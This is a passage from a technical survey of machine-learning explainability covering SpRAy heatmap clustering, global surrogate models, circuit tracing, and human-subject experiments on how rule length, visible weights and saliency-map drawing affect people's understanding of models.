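*GNNXEMPLAR* (Armgaan, Jain and colleagues, 2025) explains graph neural networks, which classify items in a network, such as accounts linked by payments. It chooses cases by how many other items they cover. A case covers an item if it is among the item's nearest neighbours in the model's internal representation and the model predicts the same label for both. Repeatedly adding the case that increases coverage most guarantees at least 63 per cent of the best possible coverage for that number of cases. A language model then writes a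 rule for each case and revises it after testing it on items that the case covers and items that it doesn't.

The final explanation of a label joins these rules with "or", so an item gets the label if it satisfies any of them. This turns a handful of cases into a claim about every item, but the rules' errors can add up. If each of ten rules wrongly includes a different 1 per cent of the items, the combined rule wrongly includes 10 per cent. The 63 per cent guarantee covers only how many items the chosen cases cover, not whether the rules are correct.

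### Clustering heatmaps

An image classifier may use several distinct strategies, and averaging its heatmaps would blur them together. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, introduced spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) to find them. The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer. The method has four steps:

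1. Make a heatmap for every image of interest with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the network, each unit dividing its share among the units that fed it in proportion to their contributions.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to one small size.
3. Group similar heatmaps by spectral clustering.
4. Show the groups to a person, who works out what each has in common.

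Spectral clustering treats the heatmaps as a network in which similar ones have strong links. If S is the table of link strengths and D is the diagonal matrix of its row totals, the matrix I − D⁻¹S has one eigenvalue of zero for every completely separate group. The number of eigenvalues near zero before a jump therefore suggests how many groups there are.

Lapuschkin and colleagues applied SpRAy to a classifier trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of 9,963 photographs. The horse images formed four clusters. The heatmaps highlighted a horse and rider in one cluster, hurdles and other riding equipment in another, and a source tag in the remaining two. The tag is a line of text in the corner of about a fifth of the horse photographs. Removing it made the classifier miss the horse, and adding it to a picture of a car changed the label to "horse". These tests are stronger evidence than the clusters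 because they show that the tag changes the output.

SpRAy also revealed a problem that people had missed when they looked through a neural network's heatmaps. The network recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding that software had added to make the pictures square. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

The horse results also show that the method can wrongly split one strategy in two. It put portrait and landscape photographs in separate tag groups because the tag was in a different place. It can also merge two strategies that use the same pixels, such as relying on a digit's colour and relying on its shape. Delzer and Bender (2026) explain in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* that attributions to the network's deeper layers can separate such strategies, although people can't read those attributions as heatmaps.

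When Delzer and Bender used SpRAy to label training images, it worked poorly on complex features and on groups with very few members. Those small groups matter because analysts would most like help finding rare strategies. An extension in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) scores how separable the clusters are to help flag suspicious ones, but a person must still decide whether a strategy is legitimate. Clustering also presupposes distinct strategies, whereas the lender's slopes vary continuously from one applicant to the next, so any division into groups would be arbitrary.

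### Global surrogates

A global surrogate approximates a model across a whole dataset instead of around one input. The analyst runs the complex model on many inputs, fits a small decision tree or another readable model to its outputs, and measures how often the two agree on new inputs.

For the lender, the best tree with a single split approves everyone with income above 4. It agrees with the lender on 72 per cent of the cube. Two more splits raise this to 83 per cent:

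- If income is above 4, approve when savings are above 2.9.
- If income is 4 or less, approve when debt is below 1.9.

The lender approves both A and B, but this tree approves A and refuses B. Because the lender treats income and savings alike, swapping the two features in the tree does not change its fidelity. The swapped tree approves B and refuses A. Two surrogates with equal fidelity can therefore contradict each other about individuals, and a reader who sees only one might conclude that the lender gives more weight to income or to savings, depending on the tree. Adding splits would reduce the disagreement, but the trees would take longer to read.

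Circuit tracing, which the AI company Anthropic published in 2025, uses a different kind of surrogate to study language models. It replaces parts of the model with a network whose units are easier to interpret. For one prompt, an attribution graph shows which of these units contributed to which others and to the next word. The graph is local, and another prompt can produce a different one. The connection weights between the units are the same for every prompt, so in principle they give a global description. But many strong connections link units that are rarely active together, so they have little effect in practice. The researchers therefore adjusted the weights by how the units behave over a large set of texts, which makes the result an average that depends on the texts chosen. Later work that year added explanations of attention, which the original graphs took as given, but these also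 apply to only one prompt at a time.

### Whether enough local explanations add up

In principle, local explanations can be combined into a global one, because a smooth model's gradient at every input, together with its output at one input, determines the whole function. In the lender's model, the slope for income is 3 when savings are 3, 8 when savings are 8 and 1 when savings are 1, so an analyst can guess that the slope equals savings. Averaging the slopes loses this pattern because it separates each slope from its applicant, but plotting them against savings would keep it. Finding a pattern this way is far harder for an image classifier, where each gradient has thousands of entries.

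Sampling can also hide some of the model's behaviour. If the source tag appears in a fifth of the horse photographs, an analyst who checks ten at random has an 11 per cent chance of seeing none with a tag. If a strategy affects one input in a thousand, an analyst who checks a thousand heatmaps still has a 37 per cent chance of missing it. No sample from the dataset can show how the model treats inputs unlike anything in it.

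Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg asked how many explanations an outsider needs to check whether a company's explanations match its model. The outsider sees a random sample of inputs, with the model's label and the company's explanation for each. Each explanation gives a region around the input and a simple rule for the labels inside it. Checking the rule requires other sampled inputs in the same region, so the number of inputs needed is roughly inversely proportional to the share of the data in the smallest region. If the rule for applicant A covers 9 per cent of applicants, a sample of 1,000 provides about 90 tests. Getting even one test of a rule that covers one applicant in 20,000 takes a sample of about 20,000.

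Regions can easily be that small when there are many features. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg describe data on three nested spheres in d dimensions, where the middle sphere has one label and the other two have the opposite label. Any linear explanation on a ball centred on the outer sphere either gets at least a sixth of the data in the ball wrong or covers at most 3^(1−d) of all the data. With ten features, that is one input in 19,683. Covering the outer sphere with explanations that each get less than a sixth wrong would take at least 6,561 of them, or more than 387 million with 20 features.

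This is a constructed example, and the general result is that any given outsider will fail on some model and some set of explanations, not on all of them. Someone who can run the model freely is much better placed, because they can create as many inputs as they like inside a region. The analysis doesn't apply to Shapley values. They come with no region, so it is unclear which other applicants they are supposed to describe.

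## What makes a representation easy to read

A decision tree, a list of rules and a plot can describe the same model equally faithfully but take different amounts of effort to read. Counting rules or features gives only a rough idea of that effort, so researchers observe how well people perform a task using the representation.

### Simulatability and other measures

Suppose a reader has the lender's rule, which approves a loan when income × savings exceeds 4 × debt. Researchers could set three kinds of task:

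- **Simulation:** predict the output for a new input, such as the decision on applicant A, who has income 8, savings 3 and debt 4. A representation's simulatability is how well people can do this after seeing it.
- **Counterfactual:** decide whether a change to the input would change the output, for example if A's savings fell to 2.
- **Verification:** check whether a stated output, such as "refuse" for A, is the one the model gives.

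Researchers can also time people's answers or ask them how difficult the task was. *From outputs to insights*, a survey of explanations for text classifiers, describes experiments in which people chose which of two explanations was easier to understand. The field still has no standard way to define or evaluate explainability, according to *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues, 2025).

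Different measures of readability can favour different representations. People may apply a ten-line rule as accurately as a two-line one, but more slowly. Ratings show how hard a task felt, not whether people got it right. People may also predict correctly without using the representation, because anyone who assumes that lenders dislike debt will get some of the lender's decisions right. One remedy is to include a comparison group that doesn't see the representation. Another is to combine prediction tasks with interviews to study how people think the system works, as Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019) recommend in *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*.

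### Rule length and new concepts

In *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) varied the complexity of decision sets, which are collections of independent if-then rules. The rules described which foods or medicines suited imaginary aliens, so participants could not answer from prior knowledge. A rule might be that calm aliens want vegetables, and participants had to work out what to serve an alien from a few observations about it.

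The researchers recruited 900 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, with 150 in each of six experiments. Three experiments used foods and three used medicines. In each set of three, one experiment varied the number of lines in the decision set (2, 5 or 10) and the number of terms in each rule's outcome (2 or 5). A second introduced 1, 3 or 5 new concepts, and the third varied how often the relevant conditions appeared.

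A new concept here is a combination of conditions that the rules use as a unit. A description of the lender could define "secure" as "income above 7 and savings above 2.5", then give the rule that the lender approves secure applicants with debt of at most 4. It could instead spell out both conditions in the rule. Lage and colleagues tested named and spelt-out concepts.

The table gives the estimated effects on response time, with the range across the two subjects:

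| Change to the decision set | Effect on response time |
|---|---|
| One more line | 1.0 to 1.2 seconds longer |
| One more term in each outcome | 1.6 to 2.4 seconds longer |
| One more new concept | 5.9 to 6.0 seconds longer |
| Concepts spelt out instead of named | 7.9 to 13.0 seconds shorter |
| One more repetition of the conditions | 0.9 to 1.9 seconds longer |

The effects of new concepts were statistically clear for both subjects, but the effects of length were clear for only one. The effect of repetition could be due to chance. None of these changes clearly affected accuracy, probably because the researchers had told participants to put accuracy before speed.

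Going from one new concept to five added about 24 seconds, while going from two lines to ten added only 8 or 9. But this comparison understates the effect of length relative to that of new concepts. As Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) explain in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, a longer account of the same experiments, participants needed every new concept to reach the answer but could skip many of the extra lines. The result may therefore reflect the extra reasoning steps more than the unfamiliarity of the ideas.

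The advantage of spelling concepts out surprised Lage and colleagues, who had expected names to save time. Named concepts may have made the rules harder to scan, since readers had to look up each definition on another line. Each name also appeared only twice in the rules, so readers had little chance to benefit from learning it. The researchers suggest testing whether names help when the concept is familiar or appears more often.

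Counterfactual questions took people 9 to 21 seconds longer to answer than simulation questions, and in the experiments on length, the odds of a correct answer were less than a quarter as high. A refused applicant who wants to know what would change the decision is asking a counterfactual question, so testing only simulation can make a representation seem more useful to that applicant than it is. But the types of complexity had similar relative effects in all three tasks, which supports using simulation, the quickest task, to compare versions of a decision set.

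Difficulty ratings mostly followed response times, but this may be partly because participants received a flat fee, so slower questions lowered their hourly earnings. Only 367 of the 900 recruits passed the practice questions and stayed in the analysis, and people who struggle with logical rules might react differently to longer or more complicated ones.

A shorter representation isn't always more useful. *What makes classification trees comprehensible* warns that equating comprehensibility with low complexity could produce over-simple models that are neither accurate nor comprehensible. Lage and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Kulesza and others, in which people needed a fairly complete explanation to form an accurate idea of how a recommendation system worked. The right measure of simplicity may also depend on the dataset. When Gershman, Doshi-Velez and their co-authors used people's responses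 to guide the search for a model, the results tended to favour different measures on different datasets.

### Number of features and visible weights

More information about a model can make its output harder to predict. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of flats in one New York neighbourhood with help from a linear model. A linear model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results.

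In the first experiment, some participants used a model with two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others used a model with eight. Some saw the model's weights, including $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot, while others saw only its predictions. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each flat, and the two models gave the same rounded predictions for all but one of the test flats, so differences in participants' behaviour came from how the model was presented.

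After ten practice flats, participants guessed what the model would predict for new ones. Errors were smallest among people who saw a formula with two weights and largest among those who saw the full formula with eight. Even people who had seen only the model's past predictions did better than the eight-weight group. The poor result is probably due to the formula's length, since each prediction takes eight multiplications instead of two. Low fidelity can't explain it, because the formula is a complete and exact global representation of the model. The researchers noticed this disadvantage only after seeing the data, but it appeared again in a second experiment with 750 new participants and lower flat prices.

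Being able to predict the model didn't help people use it. On ordinary flats, participants would have done better on average by copying the model's price than by adjusting it. Those who saw a model with two visible weights stayed no closer to its price than those whose model had eight hidden weights, although in the first experiment they reported a quarter of a point more confidence in the model on a five-point scale.

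Visible weights also made people worse at correcting one of the model's mistakes. The model overpriced an invented flat of 726 square feet with one bedroom and three bathrooms, because the bathrooms added $1,050,000 to the prediction, more than the $726,000 for the floor area. Participants in every group stayed too close to the model's price, and those who saw the weights stayed closer than those who didn't.

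Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers distracted people from the flat's odd layout. In their third experiment, participants priced every flat before they met the model, and visible weights no longer put them at a disadvantage. The fourth experiment tested this explanation more directly by showing some participants a warning about the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Visible weights again made people correct the model less if they saw no warning, but made no clear difference if they saw one.

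The researchers call the cause "information overload", but the fourth experiment used only the two-feature model, and two weights are not much information. Distraction is a more plausible description. Alternatively, people who can follow a calculation may find its result more reasonable. The warning can't rule this out, because it told participants directly what to look for. In either case, a representation that helps people predict a model may not help them notice its errors.

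Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest asking people for their own estimate first, flagging unusual cases and hiding the weights until someone asks for them. Their third and fourth experiments support the first two suggestions, but they didn't test hiding the weights.

### Tables, trees and rules

The same behaviour can be easier or harder to read depending on its layout. For example, the three-split tree that imitates the lender can become a decision table:

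| Income | Savings | Debt | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 4 | Above 2.9 | Any | Approve |
| Above 4 | 2.9 or less | Any | Refuse |
| 4 or less | Any | Below 1.9 | Approve |
| 4 or less | Any | 1.9 or more | Refuse |

The tree gives every applicant the same decision as the table does, so the two have the same scope and fidelity. A reader of the tree follows branches from the top, while a reader of the table looks for the matching row.

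*An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule based predictive models* (Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues, 2011) compared decision tables with binary trees and two kinds of rules. Propositional rules test one feature at a time, as in "income above 4". Oblique rules combine several features in a weighted sum, as in "3 × income + 8 × savings − 4 × debt is above 24", so the reader has to do arithmetic. People answered questions more accurately, quickly and confidently with tables, and most chose tables as the easiest to use.

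The measures agree here, which is more convincing than a preference alone, but the result may still depend on the task. Lage and colleagues note that this experiment was about credit scoring, whereas a 1992 study found that people preferred trees to tables for games. A table suits someone looking up one applicant, but it grows quickly if every combination of conditions needs its own row. A tree may be better for following a sequence of choices.

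Lage and colleagues also cite a 2016 experiment by Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec in which people described parts of a decision boundary faster and more accurately with decision sets than with rule lists. A rule in a rule list applies only if none of the earlier ones do, so a reader who finds a matching rule must also check every rule above it.

In pilot studies, Lage and colleagues found that people seemed to follow rules more easily when they were written as separate lines rather than as paragraphs. Colouring the conditions blue and the outcomes orange also seemed to help.

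### The shape of the model's behaviour

Some behaviour is hard to describe in any layout. Lage and colleagues cite Feldman's 2000 finding that people's ability to learn a concept is related to its Boolean complexity, the length of the shortest logical formula for it.

"Approve if income or savings are high" has two conditions. "Approve if exactly one of them is high" has four, because it must be written as "income is high and savings are not, or savings are high and income is not". Presenting the second rule as a table may help, but the reader still has to consider both features together.

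However, how short a description can be depends on which operations it can use. The lender's rule is short when written with multiplication, but a tree that tests one feature at a time can only approximate it. A plot of income against savings at a fixed debt shows the boundary as a single curve, which a reader can follow without multiplying anything. Plots are therefore better suited to smooth curved boundaries, and tables to rules with a few exact cut-offs.

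The flats experiment suggests that people can miss a pattern of errors even when it is simple. The model overpriced flats with too many bathrooms for their bedrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found this weakness by reading the model's weights and used it to design the unusual flats. Participants who saw the same weights were no better at spotting the problem than those who didn't. The researchers had been looking for inputs on which the model would fail, while the participants were estimating prices.

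### Masks, contours and heatmaps

Software usually rescales a saliency map's values to run from 0 to 1 before it turns them into colours. Two settings then control the picture. Every value below p₀ gets the darkest colour, and every value above p₁ gets the brightest. Between them, a value t has the position

(t − p₀)/(p₁ − p₀)

on the colour scale. A pixel with a value of 0.5 gets the middle colour if the settings are 0 and 1, the darkest if they are 0.5 and 1, and the brightest if they are 0 and 0.5. The attribution is the same each time, but the reader sees a different picture.

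If p₀ and p₁ are equal, the result is a mask, which only separates pixels above the threshold from those below it. A third option is to draw contours, lines that join points of equal value, like the height lines on a walking map. Contours drawn over the photograph leave most of it visible.

Zhao, Li and Berger (2023), in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, tested whether the way a saliency map is drawn affects people's judgement of how well it fits an object. They assigned 30 people each to masks, contours or heatmaps. For each of 60 photographs, participants saw one Grad-CAM map drawn with nine settings and selected the versions, if any, that they thought captured an outlined object.

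The researchers deliberately chose ambiguous maps. A third covered most of the object but also much of the background, a third covered too little of the object, and the rest overlapped it partially. The researchers scored how well each map fit the object from 0 to 1 by overlap, the measure Schneider used for boxes on artworks.

| Versions accepted, out of nine | Masks | Contours | Heatmaps |
|---|---|---|---|
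| Increase for each 0.1 of overlap | 0.44 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Average for maps that were too large | 2.63 | 4.24 | 3.90 |

When the overlap was poor, the type of picture made little difference. As the overlap improved, people accepted more contours and heatmaps than masks. Zhao and colleagues infer that people used the gradations to discount faint regions, whereas a mask shows faint and strong regions alike. For one map of a polar bear, one participant accepted six heatmaps, while another accepted only three masks.

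People also accepted maps that were too large more readily than maps that were too small. Across all three types of picture, they accepted an average of 3.59 oversized versions and 2.41 undersized ones. A reader may therefore approve a heatmap that covers the whole object even if much of the highlighted area lies outside it.

Participants also accepted fewer versions when a map's values were spread over many levels, particularly if the map was too large. The overall effect of this spread was uncertain in the first analysis but clear for masks and contours in a second. The object's outline didn't change the effect of the picture type, although Zhao and colleagues had expected objects with simple outlines to be easier to judge. People accepted more versions for objects with complicated outlines.

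Contours may take more effort to read than heatmaps. Participants rated their mental effort at 5.6 for contours and 4.97 for heatmaps, although the margins of error overlap. If the difference is real, pictures that lead to similar judgements can still differ in how easy they are to read.

People preferred a low threshold when the map covered too little and a high one when it covered too much, because raising the threshold shrinks the highlighted area. For heatmaps, the lower limit p₀ had the strongest influence. Someone who adjusts the threshold for each image until the map looks right can therefore hide a poor fit. Setting the threshold in advance for all images would prevent this.

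These results are good evidence that drawing choices change people's judgements, but weaker evidence that contours and heatmaps are better than masks. People may accept more versions of a map without reading it more accurately. The nine masks varied one threshold, while the nine heatmaps varied two limits, so the counts aren't fully comparable. Participants could also compare nine versions of each map, whereas most readers see only one.

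A good fit between the map and the object also doesn't show what the model will output. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, a map highlights a beagle, so a reader might expect the label "beagle", but the model predicts "grass". Other experiments have directly tested whether saliency maps help people predict a model's output.

### Axes, positions and colours

Boundary plots, decision maps and saliency maps all use position and colour, but with different meanings:

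| Picture | What a position means | What a colour means |
|---|---|---|
| Two-feature boundary plot | Values of two known features | The model's label, sometimes with its confidence |
| Decision map | A place in a layout without units | The model's label for a generated input |
| Saliency map | A place in the original image | The size of an attribution |

A reader can find applicant A on a plot of income against savings without help, and measure how much savings A could lose before crossing the boundary. This makes counterfactual questions about the two plotted features easy to answer. The colours are also easy to interpret, because each stands for a decision with a familiar name.

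A sharp boundary may still give a strange impression when the categories are vague. *Challenging users' perceptions of decision boundaries in machine learning systems* (Bowman and Church, 2019) describes an unfinished project on this problem. The system lets people teach a model to sort colours into categories and see the resulting boundary, although colours blend into one another without a natural dividing line.

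A decision map looks like an ordinary plot, but its axes have no units. A reader can't use income and savings to place a new applicant on it, or measure how far the applicant is from the boundary. A reader who is used to ordinary plots may try to measure the distance anyway.

A saliency map's axes need no explanation, since anyone who recognises the photograph can see which part is bright, but the brightness itself is harder to interpret. If the software divides each map's attributions by the largest one, a map whose two regions have attributions of 2 and 1 gets the same colours as a map with 200 and 100. The reader can compare regions within one map, but can't tell which map shows the larger effect.

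A heatmap with a correct brightness scale may still omit what the reader needs to know. *GANterfactual*, a study of explanations for a classifier that detects pneumonia in X-rays, found that the classifier's decisions depended heavily on how cloudy certain areas of the lung looked. Heatmaps mostly marked where the classifier distinguished cloudy from clear lung, which could be the same place in a sick patient and a healthy one, but they didn't show how cloudy the classifier rated that area. An altered X-ray can show this by making the lung clearer or cloudier until the label changes, so the reader sees the difference in the lung itself.

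## Experiments on whether saliency maps help people predict a model

A person can find a saliency map easy to read and still not know what the classifier will do with the next image. Researchers test whether maps help by asking people to predict a classifier's outputs and comparing those who have seen maps with those who haven't.

### Predicting detections of cats and horses

Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested whether saliency maps helped 64 people with a technical background predict the output of a network that labelled photographs with the objects in them. They deliberately didn't train the network to the highest possible accuracy, so that participants would have weaknesses to discover.

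Participants predicted whether the network would report a cat (or, in half of the trials, a horse) in each of 14 new photographs, and earned 50p for each correct answer. Before each prediction, they studied 12 similar photographs and the network's outputs for them. The network had correctly reported the animal in six of these examples, missed it in three, and reported it in three where it was absent. Half of the participants also saw a heatmap beside each example, made by layer-wise relevance propagation, the method used in SpRAy. Nobody saw heatmaps of the new photographs.

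People who saw heatmaps predicted correctly 60.7 per cent of the time, compared with 55.1 per cent for people who did not, a gain of less than one correct answer per person over 14 photographs. If the maps had no effect, a difference at least this large would arise by chance 4.5 per cent of the time, just under the usual limit of 5 per cent. Half of each group also saw bar charts of the network's scores, which made no clear difference.

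Both groups did worse than someone who answered "yes" every time. The network reported the animal, rightly or wrongly, in 10 of the 14 photographs, so that strategy would have scored 71 per cent. Participants could have guessed this from the examples, because the network had reported the animal in 9 of every 12. They seem to have trusted the network too much. Their answers implied that it was right on 67 per cent of the photographs, but it was right on only 43 per cent. They predicted 79 per cent of its correct detections, but only 47 per cent of its false alarms and 37 per cent of its misses.

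The heatmaps did change what people noticed. When participants listed the features they thought the network relied on, 84 per cent of the features named by the heatmap group were ones a map could highlight, such as a horse's legs or outline, compared with 55 per cent in the other group. People without heatmaps more often mentioned general properties such as colour and background.

Alqaraawi and colleagues argue that explanations of single cases alone can't give people a solid understanding of a network. A heatmap can mark one horse's legs, but it doesn't show how far the score would fall without them or how the network treats legs in another position. Heatmaps also don't show how features combine or whether a property of the whole picture, such as contrast, affected the output. If the network misses an animal, the map is often nearly blank because it can't highlight evidence the network failed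 to find. Alqaraawi and colleagues recommend adding a global measure, such as how strongly the presence of a nose affects the label "cat" across many images.

The low scores fit this argument but don't prove it. No group in the experiment received a global measure, and the researchers tested only one network, one kind of map and two animals. The result shows that these maps of these examples were not enough, but not that every set of single cases would fall short.

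### HIVE and the experiments of Colin and colleagues

Two larger sets of experiments followed in 2022. One was HIVE, by Kim and colleagues. In one HIVE task, people saw a photograph with four heatmaps, one for each of four labels the classifier had considered. The labels had neutral names such as "class 1", so people had to choose a label using the heatmaps alone. They did better than random guessing overall, but not with every type of map, and their performance differed depending on whether the classifier was right or wrong. Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, a review of such experiments, points out that beating chance is a weak test when people have no other information. In another HIVE task, people shown heatmaps tended to accept incorrect predictions.

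Colin and colleagues asked people to predict a classifier's label in three situations. In the first, the classifier relied on a bias in its training data. In the second, it correctly told apart two very similar kinds of leaf. In the third, it often confused similar classes, such as two species of fox. Heatmaps helped people in the first two situations but not in the third. Müller suggests this was because the fox heatmaps looked almost the same whether the classifier was right or wrong.

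Colin and colleagues also tested maps that highlight whatever stands out in a picture, computed without the classifier. People given these maps did worse than people given none. The real heatmaps therefore helped because they contained information about the classifier, not simply because they highlighted part of the picture.

### Which tasks benefit

Müller reviewed 68 experiments from 52 publications, found in a search in February 2024. Of these, 47 included a comparison without maps. Among those 47, maps helped in at least one condition in 26 experiments, made no difference in at least one in 33, and did harm in at least one in 14. The counts overlap because an experiment can have several outcomes. A small effect in one condition counts as much as a large effect throughout, and only about half of the 68 experiments reported statistical tests. The counts show how much the results vary, but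 not how large the typical benefit is.

The task explains much of the variation:

| Task | Effect of saliency maps |
|---|---|
| Detecting that a classifier relies on a bias | Mostly helped |
| Learning how a classifier correctly tells similar classes apart | Helped in two studies |
| Working out why a classifier confuses similar classes | No help, sometimes harm |
| Classifying everyday images | No convincing benefit |
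| Classifying difficult images, including medical scans | Mostly no help, sometimes harm |
| Learning to recognise new categories, with maps as feedback | Helped |
| Choosing chess moves | One kind of map helped, two did harm |

Saliency maps suit bias detection because a misplaced highlight can be enough to reveal the bias. Ribeiro and colleagues, for example, deliberately trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, and people trusted it less after seeing its explanations. In one experiment that Müller describes, maps helped people judge models that relied on misleading backgrounds, but not models trained on wrong labels or models whose weights had been reset. In two experiments, people with maps were less likely to recommend a biased model for sale, but didn't reject it completely.

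None of the experiments that Müller classes as predicting a classifier's output found a consistent benefit from saliency maps. Two found that the maps didn't help, and one found that they did harm. In the others, the result depended on factors such as the type of map or whether the classifier was right.

Saliency maps usually helped people judge a classifier only when it was wrong, but helped them judge the image itself only when the classifier was right. This is probably because a map that highlights an irrelevant area can expose a classifier's mistake but can also lead a doctor to the wrong part of a scan. In one medical experiment, maps improved diagnoses when patients had the disease but led doctors to diagnose it in healthy patients.

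### Choosing between models with an oracle map

In *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023) used tasks closer to the work of building models. The 43 participants had some experience of machine learning, and each did two tasks.

In the first task, participants compared two networks that were supposed to detect trains and buses. One had learnt from correct labels, and the other from photographs in which cars, vans and trucks had the label for trains and buses. After 32 examples, participants chose which network was more likely to be right about new images, and which they would use at a station. In the second task, they saw an image and the network's output, and predicted whether blurring a large part of the image would change that output.

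One group saw no maps. The others saw one of three kinds, either beside the examples only or beside the test images as well. Two kinds came from real saliency methods, Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an image. The third was an "oracle" that the researchers drew using simple rules based on the right answer. In the first task, for example, the oracle highlighted a vehicle if the network predicted a train or bus, and some other object if it didn't. Participants could always find the right answer by comparing the two networks' oracle maps.

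| Maps | Choosing the better model | Predicting the effect of blur |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 56.9% |
| SmoothGrad, examples only | 80.0% | 65.3% |
| Grad-CAM, examples only | 68.6% | 63.1% |
| Oracle, examples only | 72.2% | 54.2% |
| SmoothGrad, examples and test images | 48.9% | 63.3% |
| Grad-CAM, examples and test images | 66.7% | 58.3% |
| Oracle, examples and test images | 75.6% | 68.1% |

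None of these results differed significantly from the group without maps. That is weak evidence that maps are useless, because each group had only about six people. In the first task, an improvement had to exceed about 16 percentage points to be significant, roughly three times the benefit Alqaraawi and colleagues found. That threshold is probably too low, because the published margins of error match those for 90 independent answers per group, but the answers came from six people answering 15 questions each.

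The oracle's score is more informative than the comparison between groups. People who saw the oracle's maps beside the test images still got about a quarter of the answers wrong, although the maps contained all the information they needed. They would probably have done better if someone had told them the rules, but people who use real saliency maps don't have such rules.

Im and colleagues also asked participants to describe the models. Five of the 12 people with oracle maps mentioned that one network predicted trains or buses when the image showed other vehicles, compared with one of the six people without maps, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the blur task, five of the six people without maps noticed that blurring didn't change the output if the network had predicted no train or bus. Only three of the 24 people with real maps mentioned this, and a gap that large would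 arise by chance about once in 500 times. People may notice a pattern without writing it down, but the result suggests that maps can distract readers from a simple rule, as visible weights seemed to do in the experiments with flats.

### The best metrics and the most useful maps

Researchers often score saliency maps by computer because experiments with people are slow and expensive. In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) checked whether these scores identify the maps that help people most. They randomly assigned 166 graduates in information or communication technology to Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation or LIME. Before collecting data, they predicted that guided backpropagation would do best with participants.

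Each participant worked through 12 object classes. For each class, they saw three images with their maps and estimated what percentage of that class the network classified correctly. They then predicted which of six other images the network would get right. Afterwards, participants rated their trust in the network and the maps, and their satisfaction with the explanations.

The researchers also computed seven metrics for the maps. Three are versions of the tests described earlier that remove or restore the highlighted parts of an image, including a removal test called deletion. Another measures how much of the highlighting falls within a box around the object. The other three measure how simple the map is and how stable it is when the image changes slightly.

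| Result | Grad-CAM | Guided backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in estimated accuracy | 18.1 points | 20.3 points | 21.3 points |
| Wrong predictions about single images | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Satisfaction, out of 5 | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.87 |
| Metrics on which it came first, out of 7 | 2 | 4 | 1 |

Guided backpropagation did best on the metrics, but people estimated the network's accuracy better with Grad-CAM than with guided backpropagation or LIME. Their predictions for single images were also significantly better with Grad-CAM than with LIME, but not significantly better than with guided backpropagation. Ratings of trust and satisfaction didn't differ significantly between the methods, so a questionnaire wouldn't have shown which one worked best.

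Guided backpropagation scored highly on popular metrics even though it failed the randomisation test described earlier. A method can therefore score well even if its maps depend little on what the network has learnt, which is a reason to doubt the metrics.

Kares and colleagues also examined whether people made better estimates for classes whose maps had better scores. They did for deletion and the box measure, in two of the three groups each. On other metrics, some groups made better estimates for classes whose maps scored worse. For example, people who used Grad-CAM or LIME made better estimates when small changes in the image changed the maps more. These findings are less secure than the comparison between methods, because the analysis covered only 12 classes, which may differ in many other ways, and treated different people's answers about the same class as independent evidence about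 the metric.

Every group saw maps, so the experiment can't show that Grad-CAM was better than no map. Its advantage was also small, at two or three percentage points in the accuracy estimates.

### Shapley values near the decision boundary

People's prior knowledge can also interfere with tests of attributions for tabular data. In *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods*, Jalali, Haslhofer and colleagues (2023) tested 46 people with a background in data science or machine learning. The model used five features to classify Boston housing as low, medium or high in price. People in a trial run had relied on their own ideas about features such as the crime rate, so the researchers renamed the features F1 to F5.

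Twenty-two participants saw explanations from SHAP, the standard software for Shapley values, and 24 saw explanations from LIME. Both groups studied three explained examples that the model had classified as low-price, then answered questions about how the features affected two new low-price cases. The model was confident about the first case, while the second was nearer the decision boundary. Correct answers earned two points and wrong answers lost one.

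With SHAP, the average score fell from 8.18 for the confident case to 5.55 for the case near the boundary. With LIME, it rose slightly, from 5.42 to 6.0. Participants were poor judges of their own understanding. Of the 20 people asked, 15 found the confident case harder, but none of those 15 answered the questions about the case near the boundary correctly.

One possible reason is that contributions for and against a label nearly cancel close to the boundary. With a baseline of zero, the lender's Shapley values for an applicant with income 9, savings 9 and debt 1 are 40.5, 40.5 and −4, so approval is easy to predict. For an applicant with income 8, savings 2.1 and debt 4, the values are 8.4, 8.4 and −16. The lender approves this applicant too, but the total is only 0.8, so a reader who slightly misjudges one bar could predict a refusal.

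This matters to anyone who reads one case at a time, because borderline cases are often the ones people most want to understand. An applicant the lender narrowly refuses has more use for an explanation than one it would never approve. The study suggests that what people learn from a few explained cases may transfer poorly to a borderline one. But it used only two test cases, which may differ in more than their distance from the boundary. All participants also saw the confident case first, so practice should have made the borderline one easier, though tiredness could have made it harder.

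Jalali and colleagues then showed participants explanations of misclassified examples and of counterfactual examples near the decision boundary. Correct predictions of the model's output rose from 20 to 31 out of 48 with LIME, and from 15 to 23 out of 44 with SHAP. Practice could explain some or all of the improvement, because participants were answering the same questions about the same test cases for a second time, and no group repeated the questions without seeing the added examples.

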